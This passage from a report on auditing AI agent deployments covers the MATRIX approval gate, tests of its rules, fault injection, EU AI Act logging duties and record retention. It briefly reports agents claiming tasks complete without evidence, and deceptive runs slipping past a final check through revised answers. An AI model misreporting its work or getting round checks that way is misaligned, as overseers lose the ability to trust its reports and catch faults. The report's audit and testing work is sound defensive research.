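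Salas compared runs with and without MATRIX in which both versions reached the expected result, or at least reported it.

| Test | Result in both versions | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action from company policies, 15 runs | Expected action in all 15 | Cited a document that didn't govern the case in 6 runs | Did so in none |
| Registering a new supplier, 3 runs | Reported complete in all 3 | Closed without valid evidence for one task | Asked for the evidence, checked it, then closed |
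| A privacy rule changes after the work, 3 runs | All work up to date in all 3 | Repeated 18 tasks | Repeated 3 tasks |

In the first test, the version without MATRIX found every document it needed but also cited others, such as a research note with no authority, although its instructions said to reject them. A version of MATRIX that reviewed the documents in every case, including harmless ones, made the same kind of mistake in two runs. The better version used 36 model calls and the version without MATRIX used 30, so the extra review step may explain some of the improvement.

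In the supplier test, the model reviewed its own plan before either version began. The review produced a complete plan but couldn't show that the work had happened. One task, on a data-processing agreement, came back marked as done without the required evidence. The version without MATRIX accepted that report every time. MATRIX kept the failed attempt on record, requested the missing evidence and then accepted a countersigned copy.

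The fall from 18 repeated tasks to 3 follows from the design of the third test. The new privacy rule affected one of six tasks, and MATRIX was told about the change. The other version had no record of what depended on the rule, so it safely repeated all six tasks in each of the three runs. The saving would be smaller if a change affected more tasks, and the record of dependencies would have to be right. An auditor can also use this record to find which approvals relied on billing's answer if that answer turns out to be false.

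A test that checked only outcomes would have scored all three comparisons as ties. The 388 matching deployments could hide similar problems, such as an owner who relied on an expired policy to approve the right script.

### A rule enforced perfectly that was still wrong

MATRIX can also refuse to decide when a required kind of policy document is missing. In 12 runs with a missing document, the model never asked for help on its own, and MATRIX forced it to ask every time. In 120 runs with complete documents, MATRIX never intervened unnecessarily. These results suggest that the rule works very well, but Salas wrote both the rule and the test cases.

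The next test used 30 new sets of documents, prepared and reviewed by separate AI sessions that hadn't seen the rule. The reviewers judged 23 sets incomplete and seven complete, and MATRIX blocked all 30.

| | Reviewers: incomplete | Reviewers: complete |
|---|---|---|
| MATRIX blocked | 23 | 7 |
| MATRIX allowed | 0 | 0 |

The rule agreed with the reviewers in 77% of cases, the same as a rule that blocked everything. Salas then adjusted the rule to allow for differences in wording and tried it on 40 sets, some of them reused. The adjusted rule allowed only three of the 20 complete sets. The AI reviewers may have made mistakes, since the first two agreed on only 26 of the original 30 sets, but that is unlikely to explain why the original rule rejected every complete set.

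The software did exactly what the rule required in both tests, which shows that a rule can be enforced perfectly and still be wrong. In the column example, a gate that requires billing's signature on every migration would also block changes to tables billing never uses. Engineers would look for a way around the gate, but an audit that checked only whether the gate followed its rule would find no fault. Auditors should read a sample of the refusals as well as the approvals, and ask someone who didn't write the rule whether each decision was right.

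Salas worked alone and invented the main test cases, which are few. The three supplier runs, for example, all repeat one case. The paper also groups earlier experiments under a framework devised after their results were known, and it does not measure human review time or performance in a real company. It is good evidence that outcomes and approvals do not always match, but it provides little evidence of how often they differ. The failed transfer test deserves more weight than the successes because it is the only one with cases prepared by someone other than the rule's author.

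### Testing the gates with deliberate faults

A gate that has never refused a request may be working correctly or broken. Fault injection checks this by submitting requests that the gate should refuse, much as planted-marker tests check handoffs. The 32 fault classes that Zheng and Yang defined for CONTINUITY are a useful starting list. For the column pipeline, the faults could include a script that differs from the approved one by a single character, an approval that has already been used, and an approval from an employee who has left. Each faulty request also needs a valid counterpart that the gate should accept, like the safe control in a planted-marker test.

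The faults should also cover retries and corrections. In a later test of a different part of MATRIX, two of three deceptive runs were wrongly closed as complete because the software checked the model's first answer but let a revised answer skip the final check. Salas changed the software to check every revision, and it then handled two unsafe and two complete cases correctly. A coding agent that resubmits a script after a refusal could unintentionally bypass the final check in the same way.

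The audit needs testing too. Zhao proposes planting known violations and keeping a complete reference record, then either deleting fields or whole records, or re-signing a log with entries removed. The test would measure the number of correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false accusations, and the time each check takes. Nobody has yet reported results from it.

Planting violations also gives a rough estimate of what the audit misses. If auditors find 18 of 20 planted violations, they are catching about 90%. Having found 12 real violations among the 400 deployments, they can then estimate a total of about 13 (12 ÷ 0.9), provided that real violations are no harder to find than planted ones. The planted changes should have harmless targets, and someone outside the audit team should keep a list of them so that they can be removed afterwards.

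### What European law requires of logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the system's supplier and the company using it.

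The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it and set these dates:

| High-risk system | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
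| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

A pipeline that maintains a customer table would probably fall outside these groups, while one that screens job applicants would fall within them.

The Act sets minimum contents only for logs from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention the approver, the approved version or the policy. It requires traceability, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act never defines the term. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published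 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The logging standard was still awaiting approval in September.

A company could comply with the recording duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still be unable to show who approved a deployment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss changes of authority, delegation and who owned the final decision. Human oversight is a separate duty under Article 14, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. In a regulated financial deployment described in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), no agent framework produced adequate evidence for each decision without extra software.

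Voluntary guidance comes closer to what an audit needs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that logs of critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. The team would still have to log the exact version and the policy, and have a second system record the effect.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

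Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may make exceptions to both duties.

Six months can be too short for an audit. If billing reads `legacy_rate` only in its annual invoice run, the damage may not appear until 11 months after the deployment. The approval record and the record of the change's effect should therefore both last at least as long as the change could cause an undiscovered fault. If either expires sooner, the auditor can no longer match them and can't tell whether the deployment was approved.

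Long retention is easier to justify for a small record. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. An auditor checking the column deployment needs digests, names, times and policy versions, but no customer data. Full prompts and tool results may contain customer data, so the team can store them separately and delete them sooner.

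Deletion can conflict with tamper resistance, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to put only a digest of the sensitive text in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. Someone could still recover a short text, such as an email address, by calculating digests of likely addresses until one matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before calculating the digest, store that value with the text, and delete both together.
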